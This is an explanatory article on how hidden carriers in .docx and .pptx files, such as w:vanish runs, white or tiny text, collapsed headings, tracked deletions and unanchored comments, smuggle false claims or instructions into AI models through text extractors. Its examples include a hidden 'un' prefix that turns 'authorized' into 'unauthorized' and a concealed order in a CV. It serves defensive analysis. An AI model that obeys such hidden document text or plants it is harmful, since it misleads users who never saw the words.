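# Hidden content in Word and PowerPoint files as a prompt injection channel

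## What an Office file contains and how its text reaches a model

A compliance report looks ordinary in Word, and nothing on its pages mentions a security certification. But an AI assistant's summary of the same file says the company has a SOC 2 Type II certification, which comes from an outside audit of how a company protects its customers' data.

Li (2026) built that report as a test for *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*. The false sentence is in the file among the other paragraphs, but a formatting property keeps Word from displaying it. The assistant worked from text that another program had extracted from the file, and the property had no effect on that program.

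Word and PowerPoint files have many places, called *carriers*, that can hold text the reader does not see. An *extractor* is the program that turns the file into plain text or Markdown for a model. The *default view* is what Word or PowerPoint shows someone who opens the file without changing any display settings. An attacker can use a carrier to hold a false statement (a *hidden claim*), as in the compliance report, or an order to the model (a *hidden instruction*).

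### The package and its parts

A .docx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive. It follows Office Open XML (OOXML), the standard that replaced Microsoft's older binary formats and has been the Office default since Office 2007. Anyone can look inside by changing the file's extension to .zip, as Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML Document* explains. The archive holds a set of smaller files, most of them XML, which is plain text with nested tags. Each of these smaller files is a *part*. A Word report with comments and a header might unpack like this:

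```
report.docx
|-- [Content_Types].xml         the type of every part
|-- _rels/.rels                 link to the main part
|-- docProps/core.xml           title, author, other properties
|-- customXml/item1.xml         data that the text can display
`-- word/
    |-- document.xml            main text
    |-- styles.xml              styles
    |-- settings.xml            document settings
    |-- comments.xml            comments
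    |-- footnotes.xml           footnotes
    |-- header1.xml             a page header
    `-- _rels/
        `-- document.xml.rels   links from the main text to other parts
```

A presentation follows the same plan, with a separate part for every slide:

```
deck.pptx
|-- [Content_Types].xml
|-- _rels/.rels
|-- docProps/core.xml
`-- ppt/
    |-- presentation.xml            the list of slides
    |-- slides/
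    |   |-- slide1.xml              text and shapes of one slide
    |   `-- _rels/slide1.xml.rels   links to its notes, comments, layout
    |-- notesSlides/notesSlide1.xml speaker notes for one slide
    |-- comments/comment1.xml       comments on one slide
    |-- slideLayouts/               templates for types of slide
    |-- slideMasters/               shared formatting and objects
    `-- theme/theme1.xml            colours and fonts
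```

Files ending in .rels hold the *relationships*, which record what each part links to. Software should follow these links rather than rely on file names. Word normally saves the main text as word/document.xml, but the Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/WordProcessingML* warns programmers not to assume this name.

Word builds the page a reader sees from several parts, including the main text, styles, headers and footers, and footnotes, and leaves other parts off the page. Microsoft calls each region of text a *story*. The main text is a story, and so is a comment, a footnote, a header or a text box, but a valid document needs only the main story. PowerPoint divides its text further. Microsoft's *Structure of a PresentationML Document* requires a separate part for each slide, plus one for its speaker notes and one for its comments if it has them. Anyone writing a program to extract a presentation's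 text therefore has to decide which parts to open.

Inside a part, the text sits in *runs*. A run is a stretch of text that shares one set of formatting properties, so a sentence with one bold word in the middle usually takes three. Here is a Word paragraph with a single run, which has a harmless marker string for its text:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>MARKER-01</w:t>
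  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The `w:t` element holds the text and `w:rPr` holds the properties. `w:vanish`, the property Li used in the compliance report, marks the run as hidden. Word reads both elements and leaves MARKER-01 off the page. A program that collects `w:t` elements and skips the properties returns MARKER-01 as ordinary text.

PowerPoint's runs are much the same, with the tags `a:r` and `a:t`, and slides and speaker notes both use them. In the sample file in Microsoft's *Working with notes slides*, the note's text is an ordinary run inside an ordinary text box. Mainly the part that contains the text identifies it as a note. If the extractor merges the parts without labeling them, that information is lost before the text reaches the model.

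### Three routes from file to model

A file's *ingestion path* is everything that happens to it between upload and the model. It includes the extractor, with its version and settings, or a step that turns pages into images.

Most applications extract the file's text. The extractor unzips the file, opens the parts that its programmers chose to support, and joins their text into one string. Some extractors are libraries for a single format, such as python-docx and python-pptx. Others, such as Microsoft's markitdown, handle several formats by calling other libraries. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes extractors in general as partial parsers that prioritize speed, portability or text coverage over faithfully reproducing what Office displays.

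Li breaks the extractor's job into three decisions: what text to include, how to interpret stored values, and what order to put the text in. The first matters most for hidden text, but the order can mislead even when nothing is hidden. OOXML stores the text boxes on a slide by their coordinates and defines no reading order. Li arranged three boxes so that the slide read "Contractor indemnifies Client", but two common ways of ordering the boxes both produced "Client indemnifies Contractor".

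According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API gives a vision-capable model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a .docx or .pptx, without any embedded images or charts. ChatGPT also extracts the digital text of an uploaded document and discards the images, and the only exception OpenAI lists is for PDFs on the Enterprise plan. A model that receives only the text of a Word file cannot check it against how the page looks.

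A program such as LibreOffice can also render the file's pages as images, which a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) then reads. Text that the program does not draw never reaches the model. The images are closer to what a person sees, but they may not match it exactly, because LibreOffice and Microsoft Office can display the same file differently.

Coding agents, which write and run their own programs, are less predictable. An agent may call a standard extractor from a script or unpack the archive and read the XML itself, and its choice can change from one run to the next. In Li's tests, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked files, while GitHub's Copilot CLI relied on standard converters. An agent that opens document.xml will find the hidden sentence with `w:vanish` next to it, so it could tell the user that Word does not show that text.

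Extraction dominates mostly because it costs less. Li says it is roughly a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document and having a model read the result, but reports processing times rather than prices. Markitdown took 63 milliseconds per document, against about 12 seconds for a pipeline that rendered each document with two engines and had a model read both versions. That ratio is closer to two hundred, and using a single engine would presumably lower it. The gap grows with the length of the document because every page adds another image. Text is also more convenient to work with. It is compact and can preserve a table's structure, and a company can split it into pieces and index it for search.

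### Why a model may obey a document

After extracting the file's text, the application gives it to the model along with the user's request. In the typical case that Microsoft (2025) describes, the application joins the two into one input. *Indirect prompt injection* occurs when the document's text contains instructions and the model follows them as though the user had given them. Microsoft also calls this a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). The attacker never interacts with the model directly and relies on a victim to supply the text.

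Prompt injection resembles an older problem with databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. Attackers learned to slip commands into form fields meant for names and addresses. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database engine cannot run the data as a command whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have a similar fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a concealed order to approve the candidate, the request and the order are both just text that comes before the answer.

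Developers tag each stretch of input as the user's words or as outside material, and train models to give the two different authority. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a piece of text largely by how it sounds, not by its tag. So the tags make an injection less likely to work but don't rule it out. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* cites the same weakness to explain why conventional input checks are not enough, and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed.

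An indirect prompt injection does not have to be hidden. Microsoft notes that an unformatted .txt file can carry one, and the model may follow an instruction printed in large black type. Attackers hide the instruction so that a human reader does not spot it and delete the file. If the hidden text is a claim rather than an order, the model does not even have to mistake the document for the user. It only has to report what the document contains, as it was asked to do.

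### Three senses of "hidden"

People use "hidden" for three situations that have little in common technically.

Sometimes Office does not draw the text at all. In the clearest example, the `w:vanish` property explicitly marks a run as hidden in the file, and the page shows no gap where the words would be.

In other cases Office draws the text but readers cannot see it, as with white letters on a white page. The letters still take up space, and a reader who selects that part of the page may notice them. The file contains no flag marking such text as hidden. White text is legible on a dark background, so software has to work out what is behind the letters before it can tell whether anyone could read them.

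Office also shows some text openly, but in a separate pane. PowerPoint, for example, displays speaker notes to whoever is editing or presenting, but not on the slide during a slide show. Most people who write notes are not trying to hide anything.

An extractor can pick up `w:vanish` runs, speaker notes and text in exactly the background colour, none of which would appear in a rendered picture of the page or slide.

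Researchers define hidden content differently. Liu and colleagues left white text, tiny text and speaker notes out of their catalogue because Office still renders the white and tiny text and gives the notes a dedicated area. Li treats the slide show as PowerPoint's default view and therefore counts notes as invisible. Both choices are defensible, but they make the totals hard to compare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 mechanisms across Word, Excel and PowerPoint, only one of them in PowerPoint, whereas Li found ten places in PowerPoint files where at least one extractor picked up text that the viewer does not see, a difference partly due to the definitions.

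### What the attacker controls

Both studies assume nearly the same attacker, who writes the file and controls its text and internal structure but not the extractor, the model or the user's prompt. The file must open in Office without a repair message and contain no macros or other executable code, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. The victim receives it as an email attachment, a template from an online library or a document on a shared drive, then gives it to an assistant with their own request.

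The attacker cannot choose what the user asks, so a false certification does harm only if someone asks for a summary or something else that touches on it. The attacker also cannot be sure which extractor the victim's assistant uses, but can test the file on their own account first.

The studies also assume that the reader looks at the file in the default view and does not switch on hidden text or open the XML, as a forensic examiner would. This is a fair picture of how people check a report before they upload it, but someone who compares the assistant's answer with the page line by line could still catch the discrepancy. The danger is greater when one person inspects the file and another relies on the model's output. For example, a colleague may have approved the document before it went to the assistant, or a company may have added it to a searchable collection, where it can affect the answers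 other employees get months later.

The damage a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the application can do. If the application only writes summaries, the attacker can do little more than mislead the reader. If it can search the user's files, send email or run commands, a successful hidden instruction could make it send private data to the attacker or act with the user's permissions. David C advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

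## Hidden, white and tiny text in Word

Anyone can hide text in Word without opening the XML. On Windows, the writer selects the text, opens the Font dialog with Ctrl+D and ticks the Hidden box, which makes the text disappear. According to Microsoft, Word for the web lacks this option, so the writer has to switch to the desktop program.

Word records the tick as `w:vanish`, the property Li used in the compliance report. It is an on/off setting. docx4java's *vanish (Hidden Text)*, from the site of a Java library for Office files, reproduces the standard's entry for it. The values `on`, `1` and `true` hide the run, while `off`, `0` and `false` show it. The bare element `<w:vanish/>` counts as on. A run can therefore contain the element and still be visible:

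```xml
<w:r>
  <w:rPr><w:vanish w:val="0"/></w:rPr>
  <w:t>MARKER-02</w:t>
</w:r>
```

An author might need this to show one phrase in a paragraph whose style hides everything else. A program that checks only for the element's name would wrongly flag MARKER-02 as hidden text.

### Hiding text through a style

A style is a named set of formatting that a document defines once, in styles.xml, and uses in many places. If the style includes `w:vanish`, every run that uses it disappears, unless the run's own formatting overrides the style. The main text then contains only the style's name:

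```xml
<!-- in styles.xml -->
<w:style w:type="character" w:styleId="Aside">
  <w:name w:val="Aside"/>
  <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
</w:style>

<!-- in document.xml -->
<w:r>
  <w:rPr><w:rStyle w:val="Aside"/></w:rPr>
  <w:t>MARKER-03</w:t>
</w:r>
```

A program that reads only document.xml cannot detect that Word hides MARKER-03. It also has to look up the text's style and any styles that style inherits from.

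Inheritance is hard to follow because the standard makes `w:vanish` a *toggle property*. When it is applied directly to a run, true hides the text and false shows it, regardless of any inherited formatting. Inside a style, true reverses the result of the earlier levels of formatting, and false leaves that result unchanged. Two levels that each turn on `w:vanish` can therefore cancel out and leave the text visible.

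Word does not fully follow this rule. Microsoft's *2.1.258 Part 1 Section 17.7.8, Paragraph Styles*, part of its list of departures from the standard, says that a paragraph style in Word sets the value outright instead of toggling it. If a table style hides its text and a paragraph style used inside the table also contains `w:vanish`, the text appears under the standard but stays hidden in Word. If the paragraph style instead sets `w:vanish` to 0, the text stays hidden under the standard but appears in Word, so a program that follows the standard exactly would get both cases wrong.

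Simple programs make cruder mistakes. Microsoft's *Remove hidden text from a word processing document* includes sample code that deletes every run in the main text body that contains a `w:vanish` element. The code never opens styles.xml, so it would leave MARKER-03 in place. It also ignores the element's value, so it would delete MARKER-02, which readers can see. It does not touch headers, footnotes or comments, which are stored in other parts of the file. Microsoft wrote the sample to teach its toolkit and does not present it as a security control, but a developer cleaning files for a model could easily copy it.

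### Two related properties

`w:specVanish` applies to the paragraph mark, the character that ends a paragraph and has its own formatting. It keeps the mark hidden even when the reader displays hidden text, so two paragraphs appear as one. According to Microsoft's *SpecVanish Class*, authors typically used it to give a paragraph's opening words a heading style so that they would appear in the table of contents. The standard lets software ignore the property on anything except a paragraph mark, so an attacker cannot use it to conceal words. At most, an extractor might return two paragraphs where the reader sees one.

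`w:webHidden` hides a run only when someone views the document as a web page. The normal paginated view still shows the run, according to docx4java's *webHidden (Web Hidden Text)*. Microsoft's *2.1.103 Part 4 Section 2.3.2.42, webHidden (Web Hidden Text)* states that Word also ignores the property when a character style sets it. The property is of little use to an attacker whose victim opens the file in the default view. It is more likely to cause false alarms, because a filter that treated `w:webHidden` like `w:vanish` would delete text that is visible on the page.

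### Showing and printing hidden text

A reader can make Word display hidden text by turning on the "Hidden text" setting under File > Options > Display. According to Microsoft's *Word Options (Display)*, the text then appears with a dotted line beneath it, but hidden text in other open documents stays hidden. The Show/Hide ¶ button on the Home tab also reveals hidden text, along with tabs, paragraph marks and other formatting marks.

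Word's "Print hidden text" option works independently of the setting that shows hidden text on screen, according to WordTips' *Printing Hidden Text*. A reader can therefore see text on screen that doesn't print, or print text that never appeared on screen. Word doesn't print the dotted line that marks hidden text on screen, so on paper the hidden words look like all the others.

Programs that control Word have a similar pair of settings. Microsoft's *Font.Hidden property (Word)* describes one property that controls whether Word displays hidden text and another, `IncludeHiddenText`, that controls whether a program receives that text when it is not displayed. An add-in that gets text from Word itself can still send a model words the user cannot see if its programmer chose the wrong setting.

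### Ordinary uses

Most people who hide text in Word have harmless reasons. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tips, Tricks & Other Helpful Hints* suggests it for making a shorter or less detailed version of a document. Microsoft's *Programmatically hide text in documents* shows developers how to hide a passage while a document prints and then restore it. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences has advice for users of a Word document whose yellow instructions stay on screen when they should be hidden. Those instructions are for the person filling in the document, but a model that received the extracted text would get them too.

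Hidden text can also enter a file without anyone ticking the box. Web pages can hide text with a style called `display: none`. According to *WordsProcessing add support for hidden text*, a feature request from the software company Telerik, converting such a page to .docx turns the concealed words into hidden text.

Estimates of how many Word files contain hidden text vary. Li found it in 71 of 1,000 files from a US government collection and national open-data portals. Liu and colleagues checked 2,000 Word files from another public dataset and found vanished runs in fewer than 2%. Differences in the files or the detection rules could explain the gap. Even at the lower rate, a large organization would have many harmless files with hidden text.

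### White and tiny text

An attacker can also hide text with ordinary formatting instead of `w:vanish`. The element `<w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/>` makes a run white. The element `w:sz` sets the font size in half-points, so 22 means 11-point text and 2 means one-point text, which is about a third of a millimetre high.

The most common way to hide text is to match its color to the background, according to Murray (2025), whose paper *PhantomLint* describes a tool that detects concealed prompts in PDFs and web pages. Job applicants have used this method in résumés. White text at normal size still leaves a blank space on the page. Tiny black text takes up almost no room, but Murray notes that it can look like a small straight line. Text that is both white and tiny avoids both problems.

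Authors often use white text that they want people to read. Many tables have white headings on a dark background:

```xml
<w:tc>
  <w:tcPr>
    <w:shd w:val="clear" w:color="auto" w:fill="1F3864"/>
  </w:tcPr>
  <w:p>
    <w:r>
      <w:rPr><w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/></w:rPr>
      <w:t>MARKER-04</w:t>
    </w:r>
  </w:p>
</w:tc>
```

The `w:shd` element fills the cell with dark blue, so the white text of MARKER-04 is easy to read. If a program deleted all white text from this file, the model would receive a table without its headings. A program that looked only for white text would also miss black text in a black cell.

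The background behind a run could be the page colour, the shading of a cell or paragraph, highlighting, the fill of a text box or a picture. Li's defence, a program called Prism that reconstructs what a reader sees, removes white text only if the page background is also white, so it keeps white text on a coloured page. To keep white text in a dark cell on a white page, as in the example above, the program must also check the cell's shading. If the background is a picture, the program also needs the position of the words on the picture, which the file does not fully determine.

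Filtering by font size is no easier, because no single size separates readable text from invisible text when the reader can zoom in. One-point type at 500% looks like five-point type, which is small but legible if it is black. A low cutoff lets slightly larger text through, and a high one removes footnote marks and small print.

Li tested this weakness with a run of half-point text, the smallest size above zero that `w:sz` can express as a whole number. The run got past both the part of Prism that reads the file's markup and a second check that converted the document to PDF and read its text layer, which includes characters of any size. Prism normally reads an image of the page instead, which should miss text that small, as a person would, but Li left that test for future work.

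### Three runs in one paragraph

The differences are easiest to see in a single paragraph. This one has an ordinary run, a vanished run and a white one-point run, on a white page:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">MARKER-SHOWN </w:t>
  </w:r>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">MARKER-VANISHED </w:t>
  </w:r>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr>
      <w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/>
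      <w:sz w:val="2"/>
    </w:rPr>
    <w:t>MARKER-WHITE</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

In the default view, the reader sees only MARKER-SHOWN. Word leaves out the run formatted as hidden when it lays out the line. It draws the white run, but in one-point type, so all twelve characters together are hardly wider than one capital letter of body text.

An extractor that ignores the properties returns this:

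```
MARKER-SHOWN MARKER-VANISHED MARKER-WHITE
```

The three strings are now equally prominent, and the model cannot tell which of them the reader saw. Word tools normally return vanished text, as all nine that Liu and colleagues tested did.

An image of the page would show what the reader sees, without the hidden run. The white, one-point run would be white pixels on a white background. Even in black it would be hard to read, because type that size is about two pixels high at 150 dots per inch.

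Converting the file to PDF before uploading it would normally remove MARKER-VANISHED but not MARKER-WHITE. According to Telerik, Word does not export hidden text to PDF. It does export white text, because that is ordinary text with a colour, so an extractor could still find MARKER-WHITE in the PDF's text layer.

| View of the paragraph | MARKER-SHOWN | MARKER-VANISHED | MARKER-WHITE |
|---|---|---|---|
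| Word, default view | Readable | Absent | Present but invisible |
| Word with hidden text switched on | Readable | Readable, with a dotted underline | Present but invisible |
| Plain extractor | Present | Present | Present |
| Image of the page | Readable | Absent | Invisible |
| Text layer of an exported PDF | Present | Absent | Present |

### Hiding part of a word

Hidden text can be as short as part of a word. Li built an audit report with a finding that a data transfer process was "authorized". Just before that word is a hidden run containing only the letters "un". Word shows "authorized", but an extractor that includes the hidden run and joins it to the next one returns "unauthorized". All six Word extractors that Li tested did this.

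The extractors are right to join runs without spaces, because Word often splits a word into several runs during editing, and adding a space between every two runs would break up ordinary words throughout the document. Their mistake is including the vanished run. Its two letters mean nothing alone, but joining them to the visible text reverses that text's meaning.

The result is hard to notice in the extracted text because "unauthorized" is a normal word in an audit report, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases won't flag it. The hidden run creates a false statement only when it joins the visible word, and on its own it is neither a claim nor an instruction. Li gave the extracted text to three current models, and all of them answered every time that the transfer was unauthorized. The same method worked with "non", "dis" and "in".

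White text would work less well here than a vanished run, which leaves no gap. Two white letters at normal size would leave a noticeable gap before "authorized", and the attacker would have to shrink them to close it.

### Collapsed headings

Word can also collapse everything under a heading, so that the reader sees only the heading until they click the small triangle beside it. Microsoft's *Collapse or expand parts of a document* presents this as a way to concentrate on one part of a long document, or to show readers a summary and let them open the details.

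Headings normally open expanded, even if the author collapsed them before closing the file. Microsoft says the author has to tick "Collapsed by default" in the Paragraph dialog to make a section open collapsed. Word for the web does not have the feature and shows the sections expanded.

The tick becomes an element called `w15:collapsed`, which Microsoft's *DocumentFormat.OpenXml.Office2013.Word Namespace* dates to Office 2013. It belongs to the heading:

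```xml
<w:p>
  <w:pPr>
    <w:pStyle w:val="Heading1"/>
    <w15:collapsed/>
  </w:pPr>
  <w:r><w:t>Appendix</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t>MARKER-FOLDED</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

The second paragraph is ordinary body text, and nothing in its own XML shows that Word has collapsed it. To detect this, a program has to find the property on the heading, check its value, and work out where the section ends, which is normally at the next heading of the same or a higher level. In *Is it possible to turn off the 2012 extensions*, a programmer complains about documents that contain `w15:collapsed` with the value false, which leaves the section open.

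Converting a Word file can keep the text under a collapsed heading but remove the only sign that readers of the original had to click to see it. In *Exporting Word with collapsed document parts*, Moll asked the makers of a conversion library why a document exported to HTML had lost its collapsed state. The reply was that Word's own HTML export gives the same result.

An extractor that reads body paragraphs should therefore return MARKER-FOLDED. This conclusion is based on the file's structure, because collapsed headings are not among the 21 mechanisms that Liu and colleagues confirmed by experiment. Collapsed headings also hide text poorly, since one click opens the section. An attacker would have to rely on the reader skipping an appendix or ignoring a dull heading.

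PowerPoint has a similarly named feature that hides much less. Collapsing a section only folds its slide thumbnails in the side pane, and the slides still appear in the slide show.

### What software can determine

A program can determine from the file whether `w:vanish` hides a run in the default view, without drawing the page. To do so, it must follow the styles, read the values and allow for Word's departures from the standard. Li's program takes about a tenth of a millisecond for a Word document.

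Detecting white or tiny text requires a judgement about what people can see. For example, the colour #FEFEFE is one step away from pure white. A program that checks only whether the text and background colours are identical would treat #FEFEFE text on a white page as visible, although no ordinary reader would notice it. Checking an image of the page may not solve the problem, because Murray found that Tesseract, a program that recognizes text in images, could read #FEFEFE letters on a white background. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before Tesseract reads them, so that Tesseract misses roughly what a person would. The Office standard cannot determine how much to blur, because that depends on a judgement about human eyesight.

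Liu and colleagues made the same distinction when they left camouflage out of their catalogue. Camouflaged text, like a vanished run, can still pass both of their experimental tests, which require that the text be invisible in a screenshot of Office and that at least one extractor return it. The two are equally bad for the victim, since the model receives words that the reader did not see.

Because of this distinction, someone checking a file by hand has to take two steps. Turning on Show/Hide ¶ reveals text formatted as hidden but leaves white text white. Selecting the whole document and giving it a dark colour and a normal size exposes white and tiny text on a white page, but it doesn't reveal text formatted as hidden.

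## Comments, tracked changes and deleted text

When someone deletes a sentence in Word with Track Changes on, Word keeps the sentence in the file, marked as deleted, until someone accepts or rejects the change. Comments also stay in the file, even after someone resolves them. An extractor can't discard this text the way it could discard text formatted as hidden, because users often want the model to read it. For example, a lawyer who asks an assistant what the other side changed in a contract needs it to read the deletions and comments.

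### How Word stores revisions

Word puts inserted runs inside a `w:ins` element and deleted runs inside `w:del`. In this sentence, a reviewer has changed a notice period from 30 days to 60:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">The supplier must give </w:t></w:r>
  <w:del w:id="1" w:author="A. Reviewer" w:date="2026-03-02T09:00:00Z">
    <w:r><w:delText>30</w:delText></w:r>
  </w:del>
  <w:ins w:id="2" w:author="A. Reviewer" w:date="2026-03-02T09:00:05Z">
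    <w:r><w:t>60</w:t></w:r>
  </w:ins>
  <w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve"> days' notice.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

The deleted number is in `w:delText` instead of the usual `w:t`, so a simple extractor that collects every `w:t` in the file will return 60 and skip 30, even if it wasn't written to handle tracked changes.

An extractor that collects every `w:t` also mishandles moved text. Word keeps a moved passage in both its old position, inside `w:moveFrom`, and its new one, inside `w:moveTo`. It normally uses `w:t` for both copies, so the extractor gives the model the passage twice. *Class OfficeParserConfig*, a documentation page for the widely used extractor Apache Tika, describes this double storage and an option to return both copies.

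When formatting changes are tracked, Word records the old formatting in an element called `w:rPrChange`, inside the run's current properties. This element contains no text for a model to read, but it can cause errors in programs that look for hidden text. If a reviewer makes a hidden run visible with Track Changes on, the old `w:vanish` stays in `w:rPrChange`. A program that removes hidden text by searching the whole run for `w:vanish` would then delete words that the reader can see.

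Each revision has an author and a date. Word takes the author's name from the user's settings, and anyone who edits the XML can change it, so the name does not prove who made the revision. Word also writes a separate record for each run, according to Tiptap's *Export tracked changes to DOCX*. A single edit across bold and plain words therefore becomes several records, and counting them can overstate the number of edits. Word's review pane groups these records back together.

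### The four views

The Review tab offers four ways to display the sentence:

| View | Text on the page | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| All Markup | The supplier must give ~~30~~ 60 days' notice. | 30 struck through and 60 underlined, in the reviewer's colour |
| Simple Markup | The supplier must give 60 days' notice. | A vertical line in the margin |
| No Markup | The supplier must give 60 days' notice. | None |
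| Original | The supplier must give 30 days' notice. | None |

Simple Markup has been Word's usual default since Word 2013, so most readers don't see deleted text when they open a file. They see a line in the margin beside each change, and clicking it switches to All Markup, which shows the deleted text. A tracked deletion is therefore a fairly poor way to hide text in an otherwise clean report, but one more line would not attract attention in a contract where nearly every paragraph already has one.

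Word's No Markup view hides tracked changes but leaves them in the file. Someone who uses it to check a document before sending it will see a clean page, but the recipient's software can still read the deleted 30. To remove it, the sender has to accept the change or use a cleaning tool such as Word's Document Inspector.

### How Office stores comments

Word keeps the text of comments in a separate part, comments.xml, and puts markers in the main text to show which words each comment refers to. A third part, commentsExtended.xml, records replies and whether someone has resolved the thread. Here is a resolved comment with one reply, without the reply's own markers:

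```xml
<!-- in document.xml -->
<w:commentRangeStart w:id="0"/>
<w:r><w:t>60 days</w:t></w:r>
<w:commentRangeEnd w:id="0"/>
<w:r><w:commentReference w:id="0"/></w:r>

<!-- in comments.xml -->
<w:comment w:id="0" w:author="A. Reviewer" w:date="2026-03-02T09:05:00Z">
  <w:p w14:paraId="1A2B3C4D"><w:r><w:t>MARKER-NOTE</w:t></w:r></w:p>
</w:comment>
<w:comment w:id="1" w:author="B. Reviewer" w:date="2026-03-02T10:00:00Z">
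  <w:p w14:paraId="5E6F7A8B"><w:r><w:t>MARKER-REPLY</w:t></w:r></w:p>
</w:comment>

<!-- in commentsExtended.xml -->
<w15:commentEx w15:paraId="1A2B3C4D" w15:done="1"/>
<w15:commentEx w15:paraId="5E6F7A8B" w15:paraIdParent="1A2B3C4D" w15:done="1"/>
```

In comments.xml, a reply looks like any other comment. Only commentsExtended.xml links it to its parent comment, with `w15:paraIdParent`, and marks the thread as resolved, with `w15:done="1"`. An extractor that reads comments.xml but not commentsExtended.xml therefore gives the model open and resolved comments without distinguishing them.

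Word's No Markup and Original views hide both comments and revisions. In current versions of Word, resolving a comment thread also removes it from the margin, although a reader can still find it in the Comments pane. A resolved comment is better hidden than a tracked deletion because it leaves no line beside the text.

A comment can also be in the file without appearing in Word. Anthropic's *Docx*, a set of instructions for its assistant Claude on working with Word files, warns that a comment stays invisible until the main text contains its markers. The warning is meant to keep Claude from forgetting the markers, but an attacker could leave them out on purpose. An extractor that reads comments.xml directly would still return the comment, while one that starts from the markers should miss it.

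PowerPoint has two comment formats. The older one stores each comment's text with its position on the slide, and the authors' names in a separate part. The newer one can attach a comment to an object or a piece of text, nests replies inside the comment they answer, and records whether the thread is active or resolved. An extractor that supports only the older format will miss comments from recent versions of PowerPoint. Comments don't appear in the slide show, but someone editing the slides can open them in a pane. PowerPoint has no counterpart to Word's `w:ins` and `w:del`, so an edited slide normally contains only its current text.

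### Accept, reject or emit both

The way an extractor handles tracked changes determines what text the model receives. Tiptap's *Import tracked changes from DOCX*, written for developers who use the company's text editor, defines three main options. Accepting the changes turns insertions into ordinary text and removes deletions. Rejecting them removes the insertions and restores the deleted text. Preserving them keeps both insertions and deletions, with their authors and dates.

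Pandoc, a free document converter, offers the same choice through its `--track-changes` option. According to Pandoc's *Reader options*, the default is `accept`. Both `accept` and `reject` leave out comments, while `all` returns insertions, deletions and comments with labels. With `all`, the comment from the earlier example would look roughly like this in Markdown:

```
[MARKER-NOTE]{.comment-start id="0" author="A. Reviewer"
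date="2026-03-02T09:05:00Z"}60 days[]{.comment-end id="0"}
```

Pandoc puts the comment in the middle of the sentence, just before the words it refers to, as one of its own test files also shows. Only the label in curly brackets separates the comment from the contract's text. If a later step strips the labels to save space, or the developer asks Pandoc for plain text, the comment becomes part of the clause.

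Pandoc's `accept` does not always match what Word does. When someone accepts the deletion of a whole numbered paragraph, Word closes the gap. Pandoc removes the words but leaves the empty paragraph, which can look like a blank list item, according to Anthropic. A model that read the result might wrongly report an empty clause.

Markitdown uses the mammoth library for Word files. In the feature request *Add to python-mammoth a capability to output Tracked Changes from Word docx*, BogdanChernyachuk explains that mammoth ignores `w:del` and keeps the contents of `w:ins`, which amounts to accepting every change. Mammoth also ignores comments by default, according to its *Convert Word documents from docx to simple and clean HTML and Markdown*. A developer can include them with a style map, a list of rules for converting Word elements to HTML, and mammoth then adds the comments at the end of the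 document.

A Word file may be able to override mammoth's default of leaving comments out. The file can contain its own style map, which mammoth applies unless the developer sets `include_embedded_style_map=False`. In principle, the sender could use that map to switch comments on. This would need testing in markitdown, but a developer who relies on mammoth to leave comments out should turn embedded style maps off.

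Python-docx handles revisions worst. According to Tensorlake, which sells its own document parser, it doesn't support tracked changes and ignores both insertions and deletions. Li also found that some Word extractors drop tracked insertions. When both the insertion and the deletion are dropped, the example sentence loses both numbers and becomes "The supplier must give days' notice", which matches neither the old contract nor the new one.

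Apache Tika has a setting for including deleted text, but only its streaming Word parser implements it. In *TIKA 2900*, a user asks how to stop Tika from adding comments to the end of the extracted text, which it did even with deleted content switched off. A developer who turns off deleted text may therefore still find comments in the output.

| Treatment of revisions | What the model receives | Example |
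|---|---|---|
| Accept | The supplier must give 60 days' notice. | Pandoc by default, mammoth |
| Reject | The supplier must give 30 days' notice. | Pandoc with `reject` |
| Emit both with labels | 30 marked as a deletion, 60 as an insertion | Pandoc with `all` |
| Emit both without labels | The supplier must give 3060 days' notice. | Pandoc with `all` and plain-text output |
| Drop both | The supplier must give days' notice. | Python-docx |

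Few users would know which of these they are getting. Liu and colleagues traced the default extractors of sixteen open-source AI projects and found that CrewAI uses python-docx, AutoGen uses markitdown and txtai uses Tika. A contract with revisions and comments could therefore reach a model in three different versions, depending on which project a company built on.

### What assistants do with comments and revisions

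Anthropic has changed the command for reading Word files in its published instructions for Claude. In a copy listed in March 2026, the command was `pandoc --track-changes=all`, so Claude would have received every comment and deletion with its author. What appears to be the latest copy, on the *docx* page of skills.sh, a directory of such instructions, has `pandoc -t markdown file.docx`. Without the `--track-changes=all` option, pandoc accepts the changes and drops the comments.

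That edit removed comments and pending deletions from what Claude ordinarily reads in a Word file. It also closed a route for hidden text, whether or not Anthropic intended it to. A customer who tested Claude with the old instructions and relied on it to summarize reviewers' comments could have lost that ability without any change to the model.

The instructions are good evidence of what Claude does, but not proof. Anthropic says they power Claude's document features but that its actual behaviour may differ. Claude can also find deleted text when it edits an existing file, regardless of how pandoc treats revisions. The current instructions have it unzip the archive and work on document.xml, which stores deleted text in `w:delText` elements.

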